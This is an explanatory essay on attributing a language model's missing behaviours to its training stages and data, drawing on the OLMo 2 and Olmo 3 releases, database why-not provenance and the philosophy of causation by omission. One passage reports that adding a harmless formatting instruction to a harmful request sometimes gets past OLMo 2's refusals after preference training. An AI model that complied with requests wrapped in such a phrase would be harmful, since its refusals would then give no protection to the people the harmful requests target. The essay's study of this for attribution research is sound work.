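# Tracing a model's missing behaviour to its training data and training stages

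## What it means for a behaviour to be missing

A behaviour is missing from a language model when people expected it by some stated standard and the model shows it rarely or never. For example, the model may fail to refuse a dangerous request, fail to produce a fact it should have learned, or give the same answer every time someone asks a question. Language models get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from written rules, so tracing a missing behaviour means finding the training data or training stage that accounts for the gap.

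An earlier version of OLMo 2, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, refuses when asked for something harmful to yell at one's parents. The later version also refuses, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)". In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tried 120 requests with such instructions on the 7-billion-parameter model. The later version gave harmful replies 7.6% of the time, and the earlier one almost never did. A single round of training separates the two versions, so something in that round took the refusal away.

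### How developers make a language model

Developers train a chat model in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage starts from the parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds) produced by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the mid-trained model, preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning follow, the second building on the first. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during this process. Some developers publish one for every major stage, as in the recent release accompanied by the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, along with the checkpoints. Most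 of the figures below come from their paper, *Olmo 3* (2025).

The tokenizer is set before any training begins. It is a fixed table for splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model takes in and outputs only tokens. The tokenizer teaches nothing by itself, but it determines which tokens exist, including a few special ones that mark where a chat turn begins and ends and that later caused trouble.

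Pretraining supplies nearly all of the text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a document, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and encyclopedia articles. A model learns grammar, facts and most of its general ability at this stage, and the first omissions also occur here. For example, the developers removed PDFs that were not in English or that exposed personal information, and their crawl stopped in December 2024.

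Mid-training is a shorter training run on text that the developers have selected or generated to teach particular skills. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, much of it maths, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning and some instructions with replies. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. A trial run without the maths, code and reasoning data produced a model that scored 0.1 at filling in the missing middle of a piece of code, against 31.7 for the final mix. Pretraining had included plenty of code, but apparently not with the middle removed for the model to fill in. Another trial, which left out the question answering and instructions instead, improved the code results but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences by about eight points.

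In another mid-training experiment, the developers formatted their instruction data with the special tokens, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could probably still do the arithmetic. It had started to emit the special tokens in its own answers, and Ettinger and colleagues attribute most of the drop to scoring software that could no longer extract the answer. The stage after mid-training, which uses long documents so that the model can handle long inputs, also lowered the maths score, from 59.8 to 54.4.

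Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies to prompts, which turns a program that continues documents into one that answers people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports using 2.1 million examples at this stage, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Models typically learn to refuse requests here, if the examples include refusals. Earlier work reviewed in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on facts new to a model can make it give false answers about facts it previously got right. Some models go through more than one stage of fine-tuning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the chat version of Olmo 3 is first fine-tuned on long reasoning, a stage it shares with the reasoning version, and then separately on instructions. Someone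 looking for the stage that changed the chat model would have to search the shared stage as well.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and shifts probability from the rejected kind to the accepted kind. The two versions of OLMo 2 differ by this stage. OLMo 2's developers collected 378,341 pairs by sampling replies from 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them. The top-scoring reply became the accepted one, and a random other reply became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri found pairs in which the accepted reply went along with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused. The stage removed some refusals that people wanted, but it also raised the GSM8K score from 53.8% to 72.5% and cut needless refusals of harmless prompts from 14.4% to 6.8%.

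Reinforcement learning is usually the last training stage. The model produces its own attempts at a task, often one whose answer a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the longest run of reinforcement learning raised the score on a test of exact instruction-following from 34.4 to 68.1, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.0 to 30.9, far more than the noise in that test. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a sharper loss. When models were given maths problems that have no answer because some necessary information is absent or ambiguous, standard reinforcement training could cut the rate at which they declined to answer by more than 80%. A likely reason is that training that rewards correct answers gives no reward for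 saying that a problem has none.

### Never learned, lost, suppressed

A dinner guest might speak no Portuguese all evening for different reasons. She may never have learned it, she may have spoken it as a child and since forgotten it, or she may speak it well but keep to English because everyone else at the table does.

A behaviour can be missing from a model in three ways. It is *never learned* when no stage of training gave the model the means to produce it. It is *lost* when an earlier checkpoint could produce it and later training removed it. It is *suppressed* when the model can still produce it but does not do so in normal use.

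Code infilling in the trial run without code data is a clear example of a behaviour that was never learned. The OLMo 2 refusals look suppressed. The later model still refuses the bare request and most versions with an added phrase, so it clearly can refuse, and the added phrase interferes in the remaining cases. The drop in factual recall during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The earlier checkpoint answered those questions, so the behaviour was once present, but a lower score does not show whether the facts are gone or only harder to elicit.

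Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) study this ambiguity for facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model that cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or may have stored it but be unable to recall it (a lost key). An accuracy score counts both as the same error. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, could complete 95–98% of the facts when they were given the original passage up to the missing name. When asked questions about the facts without time to reason first, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of them.

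Some of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored after one success in context, while recall requires success on four differently worded questions, two of which ask for the fact backwards. Wikipedia is also a common source of pretraining text, so models have probably stored fewer facts from more obscure material. Still, a wrong answer from a leading model is weak evidence that its training lacked the fact. A study of finished models also cannot show whether a missing fact was never learned or was learned and later lost; that requires an earlier checkpoint.

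Where to look for the cause of a missing behaviour depends on whether the model never learned it or learned it and then lost or suppressed it. If the model never learned it, investigators look for data that were missing from training. If the behaviour was lost or suppressed, some training stage caused that, and investigators can examine that stage's data. The remedy depends on a similar distinction. For facts that a model never stored, Calderon and colleagues point to pretraining data and model size, and for facts that it stored but cannot retrieve, they point to later training.

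### Answers that never appear still have a probability

A model does not hold one answer to a question. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens already in place:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

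Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the *log-probability* of the answer. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the answer has a probability of 0.001 and a log-probability of about −6.9 (with the natural logarithm). Values nearer to zero mean more likely answers. Doubling an answer's probability adds about 0.7 to its log-probability, whatever the starting probability.

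The function that produces these probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every possible answer has a probability, including answers that nobody will ever see. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. "BMW" received a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", received a probability close to zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above every wrong one. On average over three models, the classifier ranked the right answer first in 9% of the questions even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples. A tiny probability therefore shows how unlikely the model is to produce an answer, but not whether the model has the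 fact.

Log-probability is useful because it changes before the behaviour does. Small models score no better than chance on many maths and code tests, so their scores cannot show whether a change of data helped. Ettinger and colleagues therefore compared data mixes for such models by the log-probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. In their tests of finished models, the sampler first discarded the least likely tokens, about 5% of the probability at each step. An answer that needs one of those tokens will not appear however many samples are taken, but its log-probability can still be measured. Each log-probability applies to only one exact wording, though, as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" show, and a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways.

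### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that some part of training caused a behaviour to be missing makes a claim about a training run that never took place. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a training stage as how the model's behaviour would have changed if that stage's updates had not occurred. It compares the final model with a hypothetical one that skipped the stage but went through all the others, using some measure of behaviour, such as a log-probability.

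*Training data attribution* estimates how the model's behaviour would differ if its makers had removed, added or reweighted certain training examples. In the OLMo 2 case, one could measure the log-probability of a refusal after the request with the 50-word limit. If the refusal would have been more likely without a particular pair in the preference training, such as one whose accepted reply complied with a harmful request, that pair is a *suppressing example*.

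Only one of the two runs exists, so someone has to carry out the other or estimate its result. Olmo 3's developers carried out such comparisons in their mid-training trials. The run without maths, code and reasoning data was as long as the others, with more web text, question answering and instructions filling the space. Its result therefore reflects both what the developers took out and what they put in its place.

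A missing behaviour is harder to trace to training data than a present one. When a model does something, the examples that taught it are somewhere in the training set. When it fails to do something, the cause may be examples that pushed the other way, which can be found by considering what the model would do without them. But the cause may also be text that nobody included, and no list exists of all the documents a developer might have added. Even after a successful repair, it can be hard to tell which of these was the cause. Song and colleagues largely restored the refusals that models had lost in reinforcement training by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable. Training on ordinary problems had driven the refusals out, since the models had declined unanswerable questions more often before reinforcement training began, without any of the added problems. The added problems counteracted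 that effect rather than supplying something the models had needed all along.

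## How databases and programs explain a missing result

Training data that discouraged a behaviour and data that nobody included both have exact counterparts in databases. A database stores tables of rows, and a query is a written instruction that selects and combines those rows into a new table, called the result. A *why-not explanation* gives the reason an expected row is missing from the result. Because the query specifies every step from the stored rows to the result, a computer can work out these explanations exactly, within limits that people have to set.

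### Two explanations for one absent lawyer

Suppose a firm keeps this staff table:

| Name | Role | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | lawyer | 6 |
| Brandt | lawyer | 4 |
| Castro | accountant | 3 |
| Dunn | lawyer | 5 |

A manager runs a query for lawyers of grade 5 or above. The query filters first by profession, then by grade, and returns Adeyemi and Dunn. The manager also expected Brandt.

One way to explain Brandt's absence is to follow her row through the query. The row passes the role condition, because she is a lawyer, but the grade condition drops it. That condition is the explanation, and the matching repair is to change it to "grade 4 or above". Database researchers call a step that drops an expected row *picky*. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) describes a system that takes questions in ordinary English and highlights the words behind the picky step, such as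 a phrase that restricts a list to publications after 2005. This is harder when the picky step combines two tables, because the question may have no word for it.

The other way is to keep the query unchanged and work out what the table would have to contain for the missing person to appear. Brandt would appear if her grade were 5 or more, so the explanation is the 4 in her row. Unlike the query-step form, this form also covers people who aren't in the table. If the manager had expected Eriksen, a grade-5 lawyer whom nobody has entered, the explanation would be the missing row, since there would be no row to trace through the query's steps.

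*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) traces the query-step form to *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) and the data form to *On the provenance of non-answers to queries over extracted data* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2008). Both forms are correct for Brandt, and choosing between them takes knowledge from outside the database. The table is wrong if the firm promoted her last month and forgot to record it, and the query is wrong if the manager meant to include grade 4. The table and query may also both be right, in which case the manager was mistaken to expect her in the result.

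An explanation that names only one step can mislead when a row fails more than one condition. Castro, an accountant of grade 3, fails both the role condition and the grade condition. The query checks roles first, so a trace of his row stops there and identifies only the role condition. A query that checked grades first would give the same result, but the trace would identify only the grade condition. Changing either condition alone would still leave him out. Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in which New York is missing from a result. Correcting the step that unpacked the addresses did not bring it back, because no entry for New York was recent enough to pass a later condition on the year. The explanation therefore has to include both steps.

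### Rows that get in the way

When a query contains a "not", a result can be missing because a row exists. In the examples so far, data could cause an absence only by being missing or having the wrong value. Suppose the manager wants lawyers of grade 5 or above who are not on leave, and a second table lists Dunn as on leave. That row now excludes Dunn from the result, and deleting it would bring her back.

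Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn (2013), in *First-Order Provenance Games*, handle both kinds of cause by treating a query as a game between two players, in which a player who cannot move loses. (Provenance is the record of how a result depends on the data.) The first player claims that Dunn belongs in the result because she is a grade 5 lawyer and is not on leave. The second player picks a condition to dispute. If he disputes her role and grade, the first player points to her row in the staff table and wins. If he disputes that she is not on leave, the roles switch and he has to produce a row. He points to Dunn's row in the leave table, and the first player has no move left and loses.

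The record of this lost argument explains the absence. It contains every set of values the first player could have tried and the replies that defeat each one, but leaves out bad moves, which would have given the opponent a better outcome than necessary. Köhler and colleagues show that for queries without negation, every defeat ends at a row missing from the input. With negation, a defeat can also end at a row that is present. A defeat at a missing row resembles a behaviour the model never learned because it lacked the data, and a defeat at a present row resembles a training example that suppresses the behaviour.

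With the game, absence also needs no separate theory, because a row is missing from a query's result for the same reason that it is present in the result of the opposite query, which returns everything the original leaves out. However, the method takes a lot of computation because it builds the argument for every possible row, present or absent, before anyone has asked about a particular one. *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (Lee, Köhler and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a table of trains between four cities and a query for pairs of cities that a traveller can get between with exactly one change but not directly. The query has three variables (start, end and place of change), so the full game has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 nodes just for the ways of applying the rule.

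The PUG system's method starts from the question. It rewrites the query's rules to record failures as well as successes, fills in the values the question supplies, and discards whatever cannot affect the answer. For the question of why nobody can get from Seattle to New York with one change, only four of the 64 cases remain, one for each city where the change could happen. Changing in Washington fails because the table has no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington to New York. PUG runs the method by translating it into SQL, the standard language for database queries. It can also leave some facts undetermined and work out which updates to the data would produce the result someone wants.

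### Where the search has to stop

The four failed routes include only cities that already appear in the database. Without a limit like this, the traveller could have changed trains in any named place, and the explanation would be infinite. Database researchers therefore adopt the closed-world assumption, under which a row that is not in the database is false, and build hypothetical rows only from values that occur in the data or the query. PUG's users can restrict these rows further by setting the permitted values for each column. Otherwise, if the train table also listed prices, the explanation would include failed routes that use a price, such as 45, as a city.

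Limiting an explanation to values already in the database can leave out relevant missing rows. Köhler and colleagues describe a result that depends on the absence of several rows, one of which contains a value found nowhere in the database. The explanation omits that row, although adding it would also affect the result.

Even a bounded search can produce far too much. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance*, describe an analyst at Airbnb who wants to know why no shared rooms were available in Seattle's Queen Anne area on 9 November 2016. In their small example, one table holds six listings and another holds four rows of dates and prices. A failed derivation is one way of filling in the query's variables that might have produced a shared room but did not. There are 6 listing numbers, 6 names, 3 property types, 5 neighbourhoods and 4 prices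 to combine, which gives

6 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160

failed derivations. Only 24 of them keep one listing's number, name, property type and neighbourhood together; the rest mix the details of different listings. On the full Seattle data the count is about 15 trillion.

Some systems avoid this by returning a single failed derivation, such as "listing 8403 was not available at $130". That is true, but it does not explain why there was no shared room at any price in any building, because a result is missing only when all of its derivations fail.

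Lee and colleagues instead group derivations into patterns with blanks. One pattern covers the derivations for any shared room in an apartment in Queen Anne, whatever its listing and price, that failed because the room was unavailable on that date. On the full data, this pattern accounts for about 12.8% of the failed derivations. The program generates derivations at random rather than listing all 15 trillion, and discards the few that succeed. This works because far more possible rows are absent than present. It then selects a small set of patterns that cover many derivations but still give specific details, since a pattern made up entirely of blanks would cover every derivation without giving the analyst any information.

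Another remedy is to explain the missing result by category. *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (ten Cate, Civili and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a retailer's query for products in stock, from which the pair "product P0034, store S012" is missing. P0034 is a bluetooth headset and S012 is a shop in San Francisco. If no San Francisco shop stocks any bluetooth headset, that fact explains the missing pair and many others. If the same is true of all of California, the wider explanation is better, and the method looks for the most general one that is still true. The method needs a hierarchy of categories, which someone can supply or a program can derive from the database. Deciding whether such an explanation exists can be very slow for results with many columns, but not when the number of columns has a fixed limit.

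### How much of the blame each row deserves

A long explanation is more useful if it ranks its contents. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapt two existing definitions for this purpose, Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause and Chockler and Halpern's measure of its degree of responsibility. For a missing answer, the method starts from a list of candidate rows that are not in the database but might have been. A candidate is a *counterfactual cause* if adding it alone makes the answer appear. It is an *actual cause* if there is some set of other candidates, called a contingency set, such that the answer is still missing after someone adds the set and appears once they add the candidate as well. Its responsibility is

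ρ = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set).

Suppose the firm keeps roles and grades in separate tables, and Eriksen is in neither. She will appear in the result only if one added row makes her a lawyer and another gives her grade 5, so each row's contingency set contains just the other row, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If her role had already been entered, the grade row would be enough and would have a responsibility of 1. A candidate row that could not help in any combination has a responsibility of 0.

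For an answer that is present, the definitions work by removing rows. Meliou and colleagues use a film database in which "Musical" turns up unexpectedly among the genres of films by directors called Burton. Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* has a responsibility of 1/3 because the answer is overdetermined: two other Burtons also directed musicals, so removing *Sweeney Todd* makes no difference until both of them are gone. Ranking causes can be intractable for some queries when the answer is present, but never when it is missing. A missing answer needs at most one new row for each condition in the query that reads a table, so its contingency sets stay small, while a present answer can have any number of alternative supports to remove.

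This method takes the candidate list as input, and Meliou and colleagues leave compiling it to other work. Comer and Tannen (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, use no list and instead look for the smallest set of insertions and deletions that would make the missing row appear. They allow values from outside the database. For a fixed query in a broad class, which permits "not" only in front of stored tables, a program can find the smallest repair in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the database. If the query can be any expression in relational algebra, the general language of table operations, no program can decide in every case whether a repair exists, because that would require deciding whether the query can ever return anything.

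### Code that never ran

In an ordinary program, earlier results determine which steps run, and a missing output often comes from code that did not run. For example, a shop's program might set a price to 100, reduce it to 80 if the customer is a member, and print it. If an earlier mistake has marked a member as a non-member, the program prints 100. A common debugging technique traces a wrong value back through the lines that produced it. In this case it traces the printed price back to the line that set it to 100, which is correct. The technique misses the reduction and the faulty membership record because the reduction never ran. Programmers call this an execution omission error. One way to expose it is to run the program again with the membership condition forced to be true. The output changes to 80, which shows that the condition matters, and the programmer can then investigate why it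 was false.

The Whyline is a debugging tool that lets developers ask directly why a program did not do something. Amy Ko and Brad Myers introduced it in *Designing the Whyline* (2004) for Alice, a simple programming environment, and later built a version for Java. Ko's dissertation gives an example of its intended use, in which a developer presses a button, nothing happens, and she wants to know why. Without help, she has to guess which code is responsible. In Ko and Myers's earlier studies, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time, according to their paper *Debugging Reinvented* (2008).

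With the Java version, the developer runs the program, stops it, picks a moment in the recording and clicks on part of the output. A menu then offers questions such as why a value did not change after that moment, why a piece of code did not run, or why an object of some type never appeared. To answer, the tool uses a map of which pieces of code could have called which others. It works backwards from a line that the program never reached to a call that was never made or a condition that sent the program down a different branch. This requires more than a recording of what happened, so the Whyline also saves code that the program referred to but never ran. Ko and Myers wanted to follow those references all the way, but that would have taken too long and probably pulled in every known piece of Java code. This search is therefore also limited, because it follows references for only one step.

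In their 2008 test, novices with the Whyline were about twice as fast as experts without it. But the task concerned a painting program that drew in the wrong colour, which is something that did happen. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) reports a longer study with two tasks, in which developers with the tool were three times more successful and twice as fast. These figures are better evidence for the tool as a whole than for its handling of omissions.

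According to *Brian's Review*, a set of seminar notes on the 2004 paper, one possible answer to a "why didn't" question is that the event did happen but had no visible effect. Olmo 3's maths score of 0 after a change of format probably has the same explanation.

### The same questions about a trained model

An investigator can look for the cause of a missing behaviour in the training stages or in the training examples, which correspond roughly to the two forms of why-not explanation. A training stage resembles a query step, a training example resembles a row, and a checkpoint resembles the intermediate table between two steps. OLMo 2's refusals were present before preference training and partly gone after it, much as Brandt's row is present after the role condition and gone after the grade condition. The analogy is imperfect because a query step applies a fixed rule to data stored elsewhere,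 while a training stage has its own data. Tracing the lost refusals to preference training therefore doesn't show whether its objective or its data caused the loss. Training stages also do more than filter, since the stage that removed some refusals also improved the maths.

Brandt's row can be traced through a database because it stays a separate object until something drops it. In training, every example adjusts the same billions of parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which example changed which parameter or why. An investigator therefore cannot trace a refusal through the training stages and has to compare training runs instead.

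An investigator also has no usable list of the ways the behaviour could have arisen. The fifteen trillion derivations are a finite set that a program can sample from, but text has no comparable limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible documents of 1,000 tokens each, nearly all of them gibberish. The closed-world assumption does not hold either. A model may combine several documents to answer a question that no single document answered, and it may fail on a fact stated plainly in its training data. Explanation by category transfers better. "No San Francisco shop stocks bluetooth headsets" has the same form as "the training data had no code with the middle removed", which is roughly why a trial version of Olmo 3 could not fill in missing code. An investigator can check a statement like that without listing every document that might have helped.

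The definitions of cause and responsibility assume that an answer is either present or absent. A model's answer has a probability, so applying the definitions requires choosing a level at which the behaviour counts as restored. Suppose OLMo 2's refusals would recover to that level only after 400 preference pairs were removed, and that any 400 from a much larger group would do. By Meliou and colleagues' formula, each pair in the group would have a responsibility of 1/400, and a stricter level would make it smaller. Since all these pairs would have the same score, the ranking would be little help in choosing which to inspect. Adding data also has less predictable effects in training than in a query without negation, where an extra row can never remove a result, because one kind of training data can weaken behaviour the model learned from another kind.

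A database query gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, so comparing the results with and without a row once is enough to show that the row was a cause. But two training runs on the same examples in a different random order produce somewhat different models. If a behaviour returns after an investigator removes some data and retrains, part of the change may be due to chance. To find out how much, the investigator has to train several models with the data and several without it.

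A missing answer is in one respect easier to investigate in a model than in a database, because an investigator can measure small changes towards it. Brandt misses the list by one grade and Castro by two grades and a profession, but both are equally absent from the database result. Raising Castro from grade 3 to grade 4 leaves that result unchanged, so it doesn't show that the change was a step in the right direction. In a model, even an unlikely answer has a log-probability with a gradient, a list showing how quickly the log-probability would rise or fall with a small change to each parameter. An investigator can compute this gradient even for an answer that never appears in a thousand samples. The same calculation for a training example shows which way training on that example moves the parameters. If that direction makes the expected answer less likely, the example may be a suppressing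 one. Influence estimates build on this comparison.

A gradient describes only small changes to the model's current parameters, whereas leaving out a large block of data is a large change that would have altered everything the model learned afterwards. The comparison also works for documents that were never in the training set. A gradient can help rank these by how much they would raise the expected answer's probability, but someone has to propose them first, as with Meliou and colleagues' candidate rows.

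## Stating the question so that it has an answer

A why-not question about a database is complete once someone has named the query, the stored tables and the missing row. "Why does OLMo 2 not refuse?" is less fully specified. One could answer that preference training reduced the refusals, or that nobody added preference pairs in which a harmful request came with a formatting instruction and the accepted response refused it. Both answers are true because each compares the actual training with a different alternative. The question has a single answer only after the investigator has fixed five things: the target measure, the standard by which someone expected the behaviour, the candidate causes, what replaces a cause when it is removed, and whether the question concerns this one model or the average over many training runs.

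### Five choices

The target measure is the number used to measure the behaviour. For OLMo 2, it could be the share of the 120 requests that the model refuses, or the log-probability of one particular refusal. If a model changes the wording of its refusals, that log-probability can change while the share of refused requests stays the same.

The expectation that a model should show a behaviour can come from an earlier checkpoint, from a sister model (one trained in mostly the same way), or from a written specification of how the model should behave. This choice can determine whether anything counts as missing. Compared with the earlier checkpoint, OLMo 2 is missing about half of its refusals of harmless prompts after preference training, but no sensible specification would have required those refusals. A specification can also require something that no version of the model could do, in which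 case no training stage removed it.

Investigators can find only the causes they list as candidates. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give the example of a forest fire. If their model of the fire has variables for lightning and an arsonist's match but none for unattended campfires, it cannot be used to identify a campfire as the cause. Similarly, someone who lists only preference pairs will blame some of them, even if the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) mattered as much. Zhang and colleagues define a stage as a set of training steps, so a stage's effect includes the effect of settings like the learning rate as well as the data. When they cut the learning rate tenfold partway through training a small model on handwritten digits, the estimated effects of the later steps shrank.

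An investigator who removes 1,000 preference pairs has to decide what, if anything, replaces them. They could shorten training, substitute other pairs, or keep the same pairs with the accepted and rejected replies swapped. Swapping trains the model towards refusal, so it could have a large effect even if the original pairs had little. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of removal when they retrained models to check their estimates. To remove a short stretch of training, they skipped those steps within the original run and kept the planned learning-rate schedule. To remove a whole stage, they started the next stage from the checkpoint before the skipped stage and reset the learning-rate schedule.

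The last choice is whether to ask about one model or the average across training runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* contrasts "The drought caused the famine", which is about particular events, with "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about a type of event. "These pairs removed the refusals from this model" is a claim of the first kind, and "pairs like these remove refusals" is one of the second. The answers can differ. Suppose that leaving out some pairs raises the refusal rate by 3 points on average, but chance moves single runs by 5 points in either direction. Some models trained without the pairs will refuse less than models trained with them. An auditor of a released model wants to know about that model, while a developer choosing data for the next one wants the average. According to Zhang and colleagues, most methods of training data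 attribution describe an average model.

With these choices made, the effect of a candidate cause is a difference between two training procedures:

effect = E[m(A)] − E[m(B)]

A is the actual procedure, and B is the alternative, in which the replacement takes the candidate's place. m is the target measure for the resulting model, and E is the average over the random elements of training, such as the order of the examples. For a question about one model, the investigator holds those elements fixed, so E drops out, leaving Zhang and colleagues' definition of a stage's effect. A negative effect means the candidate made the behaviour rarer.

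The standard is not in the formula, but it determines the size of the gap that the effects must account for. Suppose the standard is an earlier checkpoint that refuses 99% of the requests, and the final model refuses 92%. If the final model would have refused 95% without a certain group of pairs, that group has an effect of −3 points and accounts for three of the seven missing points.

### Why compliance rather than refusal?

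A missing behaviour need not come from any training example, but the behaviour that replaced it usually does. When OLMo 2 stopped refusing, it complied instead. The question "why did it not refuse?" can therefore become "why did it comply rather than refuse?", and an investigator can search the training set for examples that taught compliance. The suspicious preference pairs already have this form, with a complying reply accepted over a refusal.

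Some philosophers hold that all causal claims contain such a contrast, whether or not the speaker states it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three versions of this view. One puts the contrast in the effect, another puts it in the cause, and Jonathan Schaffer's puts it in both, so that c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. For OLMo 2, the full claim would be that training on these pairs rather than on neutral ones caused compliance rather than refusal. Procedure B requires replacing these pairs with neutral ones, and compliance is the behaviour that replaced refusal.

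The contrast also gives a target measure:

contrast = log P(compliance | request) − log P(refusal | request)

The contrast rises whenever compliance becomes more likely relative to refusal, so it can rise without any increase in compliance. An investigator should therefore look at both terms. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, complies 1% and gives evasive answers 9%. After more training, it refuses 9% of the time, complies 1% and evades 90%. The contrast has risen by 2.3 although the model complies no more often than before, so the better question is why it evades.

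Asking why a model gave one answer rather than another fails when no single behaviour replaced the missing one. Gemma 2 strongly favoured BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, so it is reasonable to ask why it answered BMW rather than Volvo. For a more obscure bus, the probability might be spread over 200 manufacturers, none above 2%. There is then no main wrong answer to ask about, and different training text may have caused each wrong answer. Loss of variety causes a similar problem. If a model tells the same joke every time, an investigator can ask why it tells that joke rather than another, but the answer may only be that the joke is popular, which doesn't explain why the other jokes disappeared. In such cases it is better to measure the missing behaviour directly, by the probability of the right answer or the number of different jokes.

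The question can also lack an answer if the alternative to the cause is vague. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that causation is well defined only when all the alternatives to the cause bear the right relation to the alternative outcomes, or none of them do. Suppose that refusals return when maths problems replace the preference pairs, but not when casual chat does. Training on these pairs rather than other data then has no definite effect until the investigator specifies what the other data is.

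### When the cause is something nobody did

Rephrasing the question replaces the missing behaviour with one the model does show, but the cause of that behaviour may still be something missing from training. The trial version of Olmo 3 without code, maths and reasoning data could not fill in missing code. A million Python files with the middle removed might have prevented that, as might a million Java files or a huge set of exercises that nobody has ever written. If anything missing that would have prevented the failure counts as a cause, the failure has endlessly many causes.

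Beebee (2004) illustrates the same problem with an example about plants. Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and they die. Most people would say that her failure to water them caused their death, since they would have lived if she had watered them. But they would also have lived if anyone else had watered them, or if the roof above them had leaked.

Beebee herself thinks that none of these absences is a cause, because causation is a relation between events and an event that never happened cannot stand in a relation to anything. "The orchids died because Flora didn't water them" is still true as an explanation, because it describes what would have happened if she had. The same sentence about a stranger abroad is equally true but doesn't help someone who wants to know whom to blame. Beebee considers counting only absences that are abnormal or break some norm,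 and accepts that this fits the way people talk. She objects that causal facts would then vary with people's standards. If Flora always gives up her favours after a month or so, there is no principled way to say whether stopping after thirty days is normal, so there would be no fact about whether stopping caused the orchids' death.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, proposes making norms part of causation itself. In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, doesn't water it either. On her account, an omission causes an event if two conditions hold. First, the omitted act would have prevented the event. Second, if the event had been prevented, it would have been normal, by some standard in force, for that act to prevent it. Barry's omission counts as a cause because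 of his promise, but Carlos's does not. The standard need not be moral; for example, alarm clocks are supposed to ring, and rain is supposed to come in April.

McGrath also argues against an earlier draft of Beebee's essay. People deny that Carlos caused the death, which goes beyond not mentioning him. If they were merely confusing explanations with causes, they should also call Carlos a cause, because on Beebee's account his failure explains the death as much as Barry's does. Beebee replies in the published essay that people also mistake explanations that are irrelevant to their purposes for false ones.

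One objection to McGrath is that causation is a natural relation, like gravity, and has nothing to do with norms. She answers that laws and regularities set standards even in a world without people. A more practical difficulty is that an omission needs to be abnormal by only one standard to count as a cause. Suppose Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water a plant and doesn't. His omission is normal given his habits, but McGrath counts it as a cause because he broke a promise. A developer's plan, a competitor's data and a customer's wishes all set standards for what a training set should contain, so a great many missing documents would count as causes by at least one of them.

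*Absence and Abnormality* argues that cases of double prevention are counterexamples to two leading norm-based accounts. In double prevention, one thing stops another that would have prevented the outcome. Data filters can work like this. Olmo 3's developers removed non-English PDFs, some of which might have prevented a failure in, say, Polish. Here the filter is an actual step that a training run can leave out, so an investigator doesn't need a norm to choose among all the absent documents.

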